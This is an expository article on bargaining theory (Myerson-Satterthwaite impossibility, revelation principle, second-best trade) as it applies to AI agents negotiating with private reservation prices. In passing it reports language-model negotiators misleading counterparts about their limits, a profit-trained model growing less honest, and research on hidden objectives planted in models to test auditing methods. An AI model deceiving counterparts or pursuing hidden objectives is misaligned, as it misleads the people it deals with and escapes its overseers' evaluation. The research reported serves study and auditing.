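# Limits of negotiated agreement among AI agents with private objectives

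## What agents with private objectives need in order to agree

An AI agent is a program, today usually running on a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision. Agents acting for different people or firms often have to negotiate over things like a price, a delivery date, a share of computing time, or the settlement of a dispute. Each agent typically has information about its own goal that the other cannot see, such as the lowest price its owner would take. Economists have studied this kind of bargaining between people for decades. Their best-known result, which Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), is that no set of rules can guarantee that a buyer and a seller with such private information make every deal that would benefit both, unless someone else puts in money. The open question for AI agents is when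 talking is still good enough, when a third party helps, and when only enforcement works. This question is already practical, since agents represented both buyers and sellers for a week in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experiment with a classified marketplace for employees at the AI company's San Francisco office.

### One sale, two secrets

Suppose a seller's agent would sell an item for as little as $60 and a buyer's agent would pay up to $80 for it, but neither knows the other's figure. Each figure is a *private value*, which is what a deal is worth to an agent, or costs it, and is known only to that agent. Theorists also call it the agent's type. It determines the agent's *reservation price*, the lowest price a seller will accept or the highest a buyer will pay.

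If a seller values an item at $60 and a buyer values it at $80, any price in between leaves both better off. At $70 each gains $10, and at $63 the seller gains $3 and the buyer $17. The total gain is $20 either way, the buyer's value minus the seller's, and the price only determines how they split it. This total is called the *gains from trade*, or surplus. If the seller instead valued the item at $80 and the buyer at $60, a sale would destroy $20 of value. The *first best* is the outcome in which the agents make every deal that benefits both sides and no others, so they would trade in the first case but not in the second.

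Each agent has some idea of what the other's private value might be. Theorists represent this as a *prior*, the probability distribution that describes what others believe about an agent's private value. The prior here is that each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Experimenters can include all of this in a language model's instructions in a few lines. The bargaining prompt in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), for instance, contains the agent's private cost or value, the formula for its payoff (for a seller, price minus cost), the payoff of zero if no trade occurs, and a prior.

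The seller has a reason not to reveal that its minimum is $60, because a buyer who believed it would offer $61. If the seller claims a minimum of $72 and the buyer believes that, the price will be above $72. The buyer has the same kind of reason to claim that it will pay no more than $65. Each exaggeration makes sense on its own, but if the seller insists on $72 and the buyer insists on $65, they will make no deal and lose the $20 gain they could have shared.

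Language models also exaggerate when they bargain. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had five models bargain over groceries. In one exchange, a seller whose true limit was $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price". OpenAI's GPT-5.2, one of the five models, also graded the agents' honesty about their own limits from 0 (outright lies) to 4. When only one side knew both limits, that side's average grade was between 1.0 and 1.3 for every model, close to the grade for misleading but technically true claims.

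### What one can ask of the rules

The two agents could haggle in free text, take turns making offers, or each submit a sealed figure and split the difference. Each of these is a *mechanism*, which is any set of rules that turns what agents say or do into an outcome and payments. Economists judge mechanisms by three conditions.

A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if each agent does best by reporting its private value truthfully when the others do. Splitting the difference between the reported values fails this test. If a buyer honestly reports $80, a seller whose value is $60 gets $70 by reporting it honestly but $78 by reporting $76. Since the seller doesn't know the buyer's value, the test compares the seller's average payoffs over all the values the buyer might have. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives a simple example. An item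 is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer, all with even odds. An honest $0 seller sells for $10 to the low-value buyer and $50 to the high-value one, an average of $30. If the same seller claims $80, the low-value buyer drops out but the high-value buyer pays $90, so lying raises the seller's average to $45.

Myerson then repaired the plan. When one side is eager and the other reluctant, the eager side now gets $20 from the sale instead of $10, but the sale doesn't happen one time in six. An eager trader now makes $33.33 on average by being honest, exactly as much as by lying. Removing the incentive to lie in this way leaves a 1-in-12 chance overall that a sale that would have benefited both sides falls through.

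A mechanism is *individually rational* if no agent expects to lose by joining, once it knows its own private value. The rule "always sell at $50" fails because a seller with a value of $60 would not join. When applied to a single agent, the term means that the agent never accepts a deal worse than no deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way. A seller with a $60 minimum that settles for $55 fails the most basic requirement, however well it does on average.

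A mechanism is *budget balanced* if it needs no money from outside, so that the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. Without this condition, it is easy to get both agents to report their values truthfully. An outsider can charge the buyer whatever value the seller reports and pay the seller whatever value the buyer reports. An agent's own report then affects whether a sale takes place but not the price that agent pays or receives, so exaggerating can only prevent good deals. But the outsider loses the entire gains from trade on every sale. In the $60 and $80 sale, the buyer pays $60, the seller receives $80, and the outsider covers the $20 difference.

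### Equilibrium under uncertainty

Theorists use *Bayesian equilibrium*, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967, to predict what agents will do under a given mechanism. Each agent has a plan that states what it would do for every private value it could have. The plan must cover values the agent does not have, because the other agent cannot tell which value is real and must respond to the whole range. The plans form an equilibrium if each gives its agent the best average outcome, given the prior and the other agent's plan.

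Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out such an equilibrium for sealed figures. Both sides name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If values are spread evenly from $0 to $100, in one equilibrium the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus $25, and the buyer bids two thirds of its value plus $8.33. (Agents whose values leave them no chance of trading can name their true figure.) The $60 seller therefore asks $65 and the $80 buyer bids $61.67, so they do not trade.

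A little arithmetic confirms that the seller has not blundered:

| The $60 seller asks | Chance of a sale | Average profit if it sells | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 22.5% | $3.75 | $0.84 |
| $65 | 15% | $7.50 | $1.13 |
| $70 | 7.5% | $11.25 | $0.84 |

Asking $5 too much loses the seller the least profitable third of its possible sales but doubles its average profit per sale. The $20 is wasted even though each agent is doing the best it can against the other's plan.

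### The revelation principle

Sealed figures are one of countless possible mechanisms. AI agents could also exchange a thousand messages, make threats, or reveal information gradually. Nobody could check every possible conversation against the three conditions, but the *revelation principle*, which several economists found independently in the 1970s, makes checking them all unnecessary.

The argument starts from any Bayesian equilibrium of any bargaining game. In that equilibrium, each agent has a plan that determines its moves from its private value. Suppose instead that each agent confidentially reports its value to a coordinator who knows both plans. The coordinator works out the moves both plans would produce for the reported values and carries out the result. If both reports are true, the outcome is the same as in the original game.

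An agent cannot gain by misreporting to the coordinator. If a $60 seller reports $70, the coordinator plays as a $70 seller would have in the original game. The $60 seller could have played that way itself, but its own plan was already the best available. Myerson and Satterthwaite say that lying to the coordinator amounts to lying to oneself. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and it reproduces the original outcome.

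In the sealed-bid example, the coordinator makes the sale if the buyer's reported value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. It sets the price by adding $50 to the sum of the two reports and dividing by three. A $60 seller and a $90 buyer trade at $66.67, as they would have with an ask of $65 and a bid of $68.33. The $60 seller and the $80 buyer still don't trade. The coordinator already exaggerates by the right amount for each agent, so inflating a report lowers that agent's expected profit. If the $60 seller reports $67.50, the coordinator in effect asks $70 on its behalf, which cuts its expected profit from $1.13 to $0.84.

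It follows that if no incentive-compatible system of truthful reports to a coordinator can reach some outcome, then no negotiation can reach it in equilibrium, regardless of its length or the language the agents use.

The principle covers only what happens in equilibrium. A mechanism may have many equilibria, and the principle doesn't predict which one the agents will reach. Even the sealed-figure game has infinitely many others, some of which yield no gains at all, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the scientific background to the economics prize that Myerson shared. Language models also need not play any equilibrium. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, found that agents running on Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, with no information about each other's limits, traded in around 92% of cases, against ceilings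 of around 74% in related theoretical models. The comparison is loose because none of those models matches the experiment, but it illustrates that agents can beat the limit by passing up chances to exaggerate, since the limit holds only for agents that take them. This restraint may not be reliable. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit, it became a stronger bargainer and a less honest one. When they trained buyer and seller together, the total gains fell below those of the untrained pair.

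### Where an AI agent's private objectives come from

Some of what is private to an AI agent comes from its *principal*, the person or firm it negotiates for. The owner may have put the $60 limit in the agent's instructions and want it kept confidential. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave. It says that when Claude negotiates for one person against an AI agent representing another, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests.

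This kind of honesty does not remove the problem. An ask of $65 is an offer, not a claim about the seller's limit, so an agent that never lies can still follow the equilibrium plan above and lose the same sales.

The agent may also have aims from its training. *Split Personality Training* (2026) warns that models may develop hidden objectives that standard evaluation cannot detect. Researchers can plant such objectives to test methods for finding them. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) did this by adding small trained components to two models. One component made the models promote a fictional dessert brand on certain prompts without changing their answers to the control prompts. A more ordinary case is agreeableness. Bergemann and colleagues observe that leading models sometimes accept deals that lose money, and attribute this to training that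 rewards fluency and agreeableness over hard bargaining.

The theorems of bargaining apply to both sources in the same way, because the only private value in them is the one that governs the agent's choices. Suppose the owner will accept no less than $60, but training has left the agent with an inclination to close deals that is equivalent to $5. The agent will then act like a seller with a reservation price of $55. The buyer can see neither the limit nor the inclination, so the buyer faces the same uncertainty as before. The difference matters to the owner, because a mechanism can be individually rational for the agent and still sell the item at $57, leaving the owner $3 worse off than with no sale.

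### Negotiation, mediation and enforcement

The coordinator in the revelation principle is a device for proofs, and real agents may have nothing like it. The arrangements they do have fall roughly into three kinds, from weakest to strongest, which *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) compares. In free negotiation, the parties talk only to each other. A *mediator* is a third party that hears them in confidence and makes recommendations it cannot enforce. An arbitrator's decision is binding, and arbitration is one example of an *enforced mechanism*, a set of rules whose outcome agents cannot escape after they have joined, even if they would then prefer to leave.

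Each arrangement can do at least as well as the weaker one before it. By the revelation principle, a mediator can copy whatever the parties would have reached by talking. An arbitrator can issue the mediator's recommendation as an order. The rules must make it best for agents to report truthfully and, with a mediator, also to follow the recommendation.

How much a mediator helps depends on how far the parties' interests conflict. In the model that Goltsman and colleagues analyse, one party knows the facts, the other makes a decision, and their preferred decisions lie a fixed distance apart on a scale where the facts run from 0 to 1. If the distance is under 1/8, talking directly works as well as the best mediator. Between 1/8 and 1/2 the mediator does strictly better, and above 1/2 no communication helps. The mediator does better by making the information it receives less precise and adding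 some randomness to its advice. It would have no advantage over direct talk if it only passed messages along.

Confidentiality matters for the same reason. Myerson's repaired plan works only if each trader reports without knowing whether the other is eager. An eager seller who first learned that the buyer was also eager would expect to gain $66.67 by pretending to be reluctant, but only $50 by telling the truth.

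Enforcement adds the power to hold agents to a bad outcome. When the coordinator declares no sale between the $60 seller and the $80 buyer, the two could still share a $20 gain by trading, so both have reason to keep negotiating. If they expect a second round, they will report differently in the first, and the plan will no longer make honesty worthwhile. A rule against a second round therefore has to be enforced. Firms in a dispute can usually turn to a court, but sovereign states cannot, because they recognise no third party with power over them, as *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) stresses. AI agents could be in either position, depending on whether a contract, a trading platform or their own code can bind them.

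## One seller and one buyer: why full efficiency is impossible

With sealed figures, a seller who would take $60 and a buyer who would pay $80 failed to trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no game can save every such sale without outside money. Their proof also shows how much money that would take, and how well agents can do without it.

### The theorem

A seller owns one indivisible item, and a buyer may want it. The seller's value v₁ lies between a₁ and b₁, and the buyer's value v₂ lies between a₂ and b₂. Each agent knows its own value and has only a prior about the other's. The theorem makes four assumptions:

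- The two values are independent, so an agent's own value tells it nothing about the other's.
- Each prior is continuous and gives some probability to every part of its range. In technical terms, it has a positive density throughout.
- The two ranges overlap by more than a single point.
- Both agents are risk neutral. They care only about their average gain, and a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not they end up with the item.

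Under these assumptions, no mechanism that is incentive compatible, individually rational and budget balanced achieves full efficiency. The revelation principle extends this result to every equilibrium of any bargaining procedure that agents are free to stay out of.

The overlap matters because without it, the seller and buyer may not need to learn each other's values to trade efficiently. If the seller's value never exceeds $50 and the buyer's is never below $50, always selling at $50 makes every beneficial sale. The density matters too, because gaps between the possible values can make full efficiency possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's value is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's is either $0 or $3, all with even odds. Selling at $2 whenever both agree then makes every beneficial sale. But if the priors put even a small probability on all the values in between, no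 mechanism can be fully efficient.

This result differs from earlier ones in requiring that each agent be free to stay out. William Vickrey had found a similar impossibility for rules that make honesty each agent's best choice whatever the other agent does. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet then showed that efficient rules without outside money exist if honesty only has to be best on average, but an agent that already knows its value may expect to lose by taking part.

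### Why honesty has to be paid for

The proof starts with a coordinator who asks both agents to report their values. P₁(v₁) is the chance that a seller who reports v₁ makes a sale, averaged over the values the buyer might have. U₁(v₁) is the expected profit of a seller who has value v₁ and reports it honestly.

A seller that values the item at $60 can always report $61. It would then receive the same payments as a seller that values the item at $61 and sell equally often, but with each sale it would give up something worth $1 less to it. If the $61 seller has a 39% chance of a sale, the $60 seller can therefore secure the $61 seller's expected profit plus 39 cents. It will lie unless the rules give it at least that much for reporting honestly.

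The $61 seller must not gain by reporting $60 either. If a $60 seller has a 40% chance of a sale, this limits the difference between their profits to 40 cents. The honest $60 seller must therefore earn between 39 and 40 cents more than the honest $61 seller. The same reasoning applies to $61 and $62, to $62 and $63, and so on up to the highest value. Adding up these differences, with the steps made as small as one likes, gives

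U₁(v₁) = U₁(b₁) + ∫ P₁(t) dt, with t running from v₁ to b₁.

The integral is the seller's *information rent*. It is the profit an agent must receive so that it does not pass itself off as a more reluctant one, and it equals the sum of the chances of a sale over all the types the agent could imitate in that way. A buyer's temptation is to claim a lower value, so its rent adds up the chances of a purchase over all the values below its own:

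U₂(v₂) = U₂(a₂) + ∫ P₂(t) dt, with t running from a₂ to v₂.

It follows that a seller with a lower value must sell at least as often as one with a higher value, and a buyer with a higher value must buy at least as often as one with a lower value. The formulas also don't contain prices, so if two mechanisms make the same sales and give the most reluctant types the same expected profit, every agent expects the same profit from both, even if their pricing rules differ. Changing only the pricing rule therefore cannot eliminate the rents.

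The rents can be large. Suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and the rules lead to every beneficial sale. A seller with value t then sells with probability 1 − t/100, which gives the $60 seller an information rent of $8. The $80 buyer's rent is $32. Both figures are averages over the partners each agent might meet, so rents and gains have to be compared across all pairs, not just against the $20 that this pair could gain.

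### The budget condition

Because the budget balances, payments cancel when the two agents' profits are added, so their combined expected profit equals the expected gains from trade. Subtracting the average information rents gives the combined expected profit of the two most reluctant types, the seller with value b₁ and the buyer with value a₂.

To average the seller's rent, it helps to ask which sellers benefit from a given sale. Let F₁(v₁) be the probability that the seller's value is below v₁, and let f₁(v₁) be the density at v₁. Letting a seller with value v₁ trade more often raises the rent of every seller with a lower value, because all of them could imitate it. Per sale, this costs F₁(v₁)/f₁(v₁), which is the weight of the sellers below v₁ relative to the weight of those at v₁. On the buyer's side, letting a buyer with value v₂ trade more often raises the rent of every buyer with a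 higher value, at a cost per sale of (1 − F₂(v₂))/f₂(v₂). If p(v₁, v₂) is the probability of a sale, then

U₁(b₁) + U₂(a₂) = the average over all pairs of p(v₁, v₂) × {[v₂ − (1 − F₂(v₂))/f₂(v₂)] − [v₁ + F₁(v₁)/f₁(v₁)]}.

The square brackets contain *virtual values*, which are values corrected for the rents that a sale creates. Individual rationality requires U₁(b₁) and U₂(a₂) to be nonnegative, so the right-hand side must be at least zero.

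Myerson and Satterthwaite also proved the converse. If a plan for when to trade satisfies this inequality, and more eager types trade at least as often as more reluctant ones, then some set of payments makes both traders willing to take part and report their values truthfully. A designer can therefore ignore prices and consider only which sales happen. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) extends the characterisation to arbitrary independent priors, including ones concentrated on a few values. It also shows that it makes no difference whether the budget has to balance for every pair of reports or only on average.

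With values spread evenly from $0 to $100, the virtual values are 2v₂ − 100 for the buyer and 2v₁ for the seller. A sale between the $60 seller and the $80 buyer creates a gain of $20, but it enters the budget as $60 − $120, a deficit of $60. A sale breaks even when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by $50, and the best sale, between a $0 seller and a $100 buyer, adds a surplus of $100. Sales with large gains can therefore finance some, but not all, of the sales with small gains.

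### The shortfall

Suppose the agents make every beneficial sale. A seller with value t then sells with probability 1 − F₂(t), the chance that the buyer's value is higher. A buyer with value t buys with probability F₁(t). The seller's average rent across types is the integral of F₁(t)(1 − F₂(t)) from a₁ to b₁, and the buyer's is the integral of the same product from a₂ to b₂.

This product has a simple meaning. It is the probability that the seller's value is below t and the buyer's is above it, so that both would accept a price of t. The expected gains from trade are also an integral of this product, taken over all prices, since the gain to a pair is just the width of the range of prices that both would accept. The seller's rent counts the prices up to b₁, and the buyer's rent counts the prices from a₂ upwards. Between them they cover every price once and the prices from a₂ to b₁ twice.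 The rents therefore exceed the gains by the part that is counted twice:

U₁(b₁) + U₂(a₂) = −∫ (1 − F₂(t)) F₁(t) dt, with t running from a₂ to b₁.

If the ranges overlap, the integral is positive and the most reluctant seller and buyer together expect to lose. At least one of them would stay out, so the mechanism is not individually rational.

The same integral is the smallest subsidy that makes fully efficient trade possible. An outsider who pays this amount at the start can compensate the most reluctant types for their loss. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that making the subsidy depend on the agents' reports cannot lower its average cost.

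Even when the seller's and buyer's ranges of possible values overlap only slightly, making every beneficial sale requires a subsidy. Suppose the seller's value is spread evenly from $0 to $100 and the buyer's from $90 to $190. A sale is then beneficial for all but one pair in 200, and the average gain is about $90. The subsidy is still about $9, because a buyer with a value of $190 can pretend it is $90, and a seller with a value of $0 can pretend it is $100.

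When the two ranges coincide, the smallest subsidy that allows full efficiency equals the entire gains from trade. An agent will report honestly about whether a sale should happen if it receives all of the gain that its report creates. With identical ranges, this makes each agent's rent as large as the whole gain. The two rents together are twice the gains from trade, so an outsider has to pay the other half.

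### The uniform case in full

The standard example has both values spread evenly from 0 to 1, where 1 can stand for $100. A sale is beneficial for half of all pairs, and in those pairs the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by 1/3 on average, so first-best gains are 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The subsidy is the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is also 1/6. A meeting could therefore produce $16.67 on average, but the buyer and the seller each require an average rent of $16.67, so someone would have to contribute another $16.67.

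Without outside money, the aim becomes the *second best*, the largest expected gains from trade that any incentive-compatible, individually rational and budget-balanced rules can achieve. In the uniform case, when the values differ by d, a sale creates a gain of d and adds 2d − 1 to the budget. The budget therefore balances only if the values differ by at least 1/2 on average across the sales that take place. Under the first best, the average difference is only 1/3, so some beneficial sales cannot take place.

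The best sales to give up are those with the smallest difference between the buyer's and seller's values, because they contribute the least gain and cause the largest deficits. If the agents trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least g, the average difference among those sales is g + (1 − g)/3. Setting this equal to 1/2 gives g = 1/4.

| | First best | Second best |
|---|---|---|
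| Smallest difference at which agents trade | 0 | 1/4 |
| Chance of a sale | 1/2 | 9/32 |
| Average gain per sale | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Expected gains from trade | 1/6 | 9/64 |
| Outside money needed | 1/6 | 0 |

The second best keeps 27/32 of the first-best gains (about 84%) but only 9/16 of the beneficial deals (about 56%). The lost deals are the small ones, which would have produced $11.90 each on average, compared with $50 for the deals that remain. Judging a group of negotiating agents by how often they reach a deal would therefore make their performance look much worse than it is.

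Myerson and Satterthwaite's solution for other priors is similar. They multiply both rent terms in the virtual values by a number α between 0 and 1, and the agents trade when the buyer's corrected value is above the seller's. Setting α = 0 gives the first best, and raising α removes the sales that require the most rent relative to the gains they produce. The right α balances the budget exactly, and in the uniform case it is 1/3. This method works when virtual values rise with values, which is true for a wide class of priors. The fraction of the gains achieved depends on the priors, but Liu and colleagues proved that it is never less than half.

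The agents receive the subsidy, so the money is not lost, but whoever pays it gets a poor return. In the uniform case, the full subsidy costs $16.67 per meeting and raises the gains from $14.06 to $16.67, an improvement of $2.60. A smaller subsidy of $6.38 per meeting gives better value. It adds $1.89 by letting the agents trade whenever their values differ by at least $12.50 instead of $25. A trading platform might pay such a subsidy to attract business, or a public agency might do so to fund a matching programme. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) studies what share of the first-best gains a subsidy of a given size can guarantee in markets of this kind.

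An intermediary may also want to take money out. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out how a broker would maximize its profit if the two agents could trade only through it. In the uniform case, the broker allows a sale only if the values differ by at least $50. Faced with a $10 seller and an $80 buyer, it buys the item for $30 and sells it for $60. The broker earns an average of $4.17 per meeting, while the total gains, including its profit, fall to $8.33, half of the first best. Three quarters of the beneficial deals never happen.

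### Splitting the difference

The seller and buyer can reach the second best for the uniform case without a coordinator by playing the sealed-price game that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, with trade at the midpoint of their two prices.

If both sides named honest prices, every beneficial sale in this game would happen, but honest pricing is not an equilibrium. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) explains why with the sale of a piano. A seller who asks for slightly more than their own value loses only sales that were barely worth making and gets a higher price on all the others. Suppose the $60 seller faces an honest buyer and asks $61. It loses a sale if the buyer's value is between $60 and $61. That happens 1% of the time and would have earned it 25 cents on average, so the expected loss is a quarter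 of a cent. In the 39% of cases in which it still sells, it gets 50 cents more, an expected gain of 19.5 cents.

The seller should keep raising its ask until the two effects balance. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, a buyer with value v₂ bids 2v₂/3 + 1/12, so the bids that matter are spread evenly up to a maximum of 3/4. Call the seller's ask s. If the seller raises it a little, the price goes up by half as much on every sale that remains, and the chance of those sales is proportional to 3/4 − s. It also loses the sale to a buyer who bids exactly s, on which it would have made s − v₁. The best ask therefore satisfies

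s − v₁ = (3/4 − s)/2, which gives s = 2v₁/3 + 1/4.

For the $60 seller, the ask is $65, and both sides of the equation equal $5. The buyer's problem is symmetric. Raising the bid r raises the price by half as much on every purchase the buyer would have made anyway, and the lowest ask the buyer can face is 1/4, so v₂ − r = (r − 1/4)/2. This gives r = 2v₂/3 + 1/12, which is the bid the seller expected, so each plan is the best reply to the other.

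The agents with the most to gain exaggerate the most. A seller who values the item at $0 asks $25, while one who values it at $60 adds only $5. A seller who values it at $75 asks for its true value and has no chance of selling, because even a buyer who values it at $100 bids only $75. A sale happens when the buyer's bid, 2v₂/3 + 1/12, is at least the seller's ask, 2v₁/3 + 1/4, which is when v₂ exceeds v₁ by at least 1/4 ($25). The second best allows exactly these sales. In the uniform case, no equilibrium of any voluntary game, with or without shading, produces larger expected gains, so redesigning the game to remove shading would not increase them.

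Splitting the difference does not generally do as well elsewhere. *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) studies a family of such games, in which the price can lie anywhere between the two offers, and finds that for almost all priors the equilibria fall short of what other rules could achieve. In the example from Myerson's lecture, where each side has two possible values, the first best is worth $35 per meeting and the best truthful plan reaches $33.33. If the agents instead split the difference between their reported values, there are three equilibria. In two, one side always claims to be reluctant while the other is honest, and the gains are $30. In the third, each eager agent lies 60% of the time, and the gains are only $20.

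The best truthful plan may not appeal to everyone. In Myerson's example, it gives an eager agent $33.33 on average and a reluctant one nothing. Another plan gives a reluctant agent the whole gain whenever it trades with an eager one. To stop eager agents from pretending to be reluctant, this plan can allow such sales only half the time, instead of five times in six. A reluctant agent then gets $5 on average and an eager one $25. Two agents that choose rules after learning their own values may therefore disagree about which to use, and a reluctant agent has reason to prefer rules that lose more sales.

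### Why intelligence and conversation do not help

The proof requires only that an agent can behave as if it had a different value, that it can refuse to take part, and that no outsider adds money. It therefore holds regardless of how well the agents reason or how much they communicate.

Even a buyer that is extremely good at reading its partner cannot detect that a seller's true minimum is $60 if the seller writes exactly what a $70 seller would write, because the two conversations are identical. The seller will do this whenever imitation earns it more than revealing its minimum, and a more capable seller is better at imitation. The buyer's skill would matter if a $70 seller could do something that a $60 seller could not copy, such as prove its value, but the theorem assumes that no such evidence exists.

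Longer conversations do not solve the problem. Whether an agent says "I would accept $60" in the first message or the five-hundredth, it needs a reason to be honest. The information rent is the smallest payoff that gives it one, and the gains from trade cannot cover that rent for every type. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that free trade would lead to efficient outcomes if there were no transaction costs. Software agents can exchange messages for almost nothing, but Myerson treats the need to give agents a reason for honesty as itself a source of transaction costs, which faster and cheaper messages do not reduce.

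Better reasoning can even make things worse, since agents that do not play an equilibrium can do better than the theorem allows. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, analysed traders who think only one or two steps ahead, as people often do in an unfamiliar game. A one-step trader assumes that the other side's offer is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100 and chooses its best reply. A two-step trader assumes that it faces a one-step trader. In the split-the-difference game with evenly spread values, this leads to the following results:

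| | One-step traders | Two-step traders | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $60 seller asks | $73.33 | $62.22 | $65.00 |
| The $80 buyer bids | $53.33 | $64.44 | $61.67 |
| Smallest difference at which they trade | $50.00 | $16.67 | $25.00 |
| Share of beneficial deals made | 25% | 69% | 56% |
| Share of first-best gains | 50% | 93% | 84% |

One-step traders are too optimistic about the offers they will meet, so they ask for too much. Two-step traders expect a very aggressive opponent, so they moderate their own offers. When two of them meet, both have been too pessimistic, and the $60 seller and the $80 buyer finally trade at $63.33. With another step of reasoning, the sale is lost again, because a seller that knows it faces a two-step buyer will ask $65.93 and a buyer that knows it faces a two-step seller will bid $60.74.

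How the rules are presented also matters for traders like these. A coordinator could ask for values and apply the second-best formula, instead of asking for prices and splitting the difference. The two procedures are equivalent in equilibrium, but one-step traders do better with the coordinator. Their crude belief that the other's report could be anything from $0 to $100 happens to be correct, so honesty is their best reply and they reach the full 84%. Two-step traders do worse with the coordinator because they also become honest, and their misplaced pessimism no longer helps.

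In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) let people communicate before they submitted sealed offers. The pairs traded more efficiently than any equilibrium permits, especially when they talked face to face. They settled on a single price that reflected both sides' values, and then both named it. This requires each side to let its value influence the price. An agent that cared only about its own profit would take advantage of a partner who did so, and the conversations worked because enough people did not.

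AI agents may be less inclined than humans to hold back. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) suggests that game-theoretic rationality may describe advanced computer agents better than it describes humans, and cites this theorem as a famous case of rational behaviour leading to inefficient outcomes. Some language models have held back so far, but an owner who trains an agent for profit has little reason to stop training while the other side's agents are still generous.

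*Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) extends the impossibility beyond Bayesian equilibrium to a wider class of assumptions about behaviour, under which the rules must still satisfy the same truthfulness condition. Crawford found that the impossibility does not carry over completely to traders whose beliefs are wrong in predictable ways, because a designer who knows their mistakes can sometimes use them to close more deals. A designer could rely on this with AI agents only if the designer knew how the agents misjudge one another and the agents' owners left those mistakes uncorrected.

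## How large the loss can be, and which assumptions cause it

When both values are spread evenly over the same range, the best possible rules keep 84% of first-best gains. Under other priors, they can keep less. Before 2026, economists had proved that the best rules always keep at least 31.7%, and in the worst example they had found, the rules could keep up to 73.6%. Liu and colleagues then proved that the best rules keep at least half of first-best gains for all independent priors, and that for some priors the share is arbitrarily close to half.

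### One half

In their proof, Liu and colleagues score a trading plan by its gains from trade, plus a bonus for each dollar it adds to the budget or minus an equal penalty for each dollar it takes out. If, for every size of the bonus and penalty, some plan scores at least half of first-best gains, then some plan balances the budget and keeps half of those gains. They build the plans one buyer value at a time, starting from the lowest. At each value they copy the plan for the value below and add sales with the cheapest sellers until they reach the target. Each added sale raises the rent of every buyer with a higher value, which makes the later steps harder, and the construction would fail if it ran out of sellers worth adding. Most of the proof shows that this never happens when the target is one half.

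To show that no higher guarantee is possible, they use a family of priors in which almost every seller is very reluctant and almost every buyer is too. On a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that the seller's value is at most s is

[kc / (kc + (1 + k)(1 − s))] raised to the power k/(1 + k),

and the buyer's prior is the mirror image. Take k = 1 and c = 0.0002, and let 1 stand for $100. Then 1% of sellers would give the item away, while 90% want more than $99. Likewise, 1% of buyers would pay $100, while 90% would pay less than $1. About one meeting in 50 could produce a beneficial sale, and first-best gains average 3.1 cents per meeting.

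Only a sale between a $0 seller and a $100 buyer adds money to the budget here, and every other sale uses some. The best plan spends that money on sales in which one agent is at its extreme. A $0 seller sells to any buyer who values the item at $25 or more, and a $100 buyer buys from any seller who values it at $75 or less. A $10 seller and a $90 buyer never trade, although together they would gain $80. These rules keep 2.0 of the 3.1 cents. As c shrinks towards zero, the share kept approaches 64% for k = 1, 54% for k = 3 and 51% for k = 9.

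In the worst case, therefore, the agents lose a large share of very small gains. The guarantees are better for more ordinary priors. Liu, Qin and Wang (2026), in *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets*, assume that as the price rises, a buyer who is still willing to pay never becomes less likely to drop out at the next dollar. Uniform, normal and exponential priors all have this property. The second best then keeps at least 72.5% of first-best gains, whatever the seller's prior. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) shows that the one-half guarantee also holds when agents trade several goods.

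### Coin tosses and fixed prices

A designer needs both priors to work out the second best. A much simpler rule is to toss a coin for who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. With values spread evenly from $0 to $100, a seller whose value is $60 asks for $80 after winning the toss, and a buyer whose value is $80 offers $40. Expected gains are $12.50 per meeting, compared with $14.06 for the second best and $16.67 for the first best.

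The coin toss always keeps at least half of the second-best gains from trade. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, gives a short proof that he traces to the economist Ilya Segal. No rules can give an agent more than it gets by making the offer. Each agent makes the offer half the time, so each gets at least half of what it would get under the second-best rules. Adding the two agents' gains gives the same bound for the total gains from trade.

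Hartline also describes a case in which the coin toss does little better than that. Suppose everyone knows that the buyer values the item at $100, and the chance that the seller accepts an offer of b dollars is 1/(100 − b), up to an offer of $99, which every seller accepts. An offer of $0 succeeds 1% of the time and an offer of $50 succeeds 2% of the time. Every offer up to $99 earns the buyer $1 on average, so the buyer may as well offer $0, and if it does, 99% of the possible sales fail. When the seller makes the offer, it asks $100 and always sells. The coin toss yields $3.30 on average, while a fixed price of $100 would yield $5.61.

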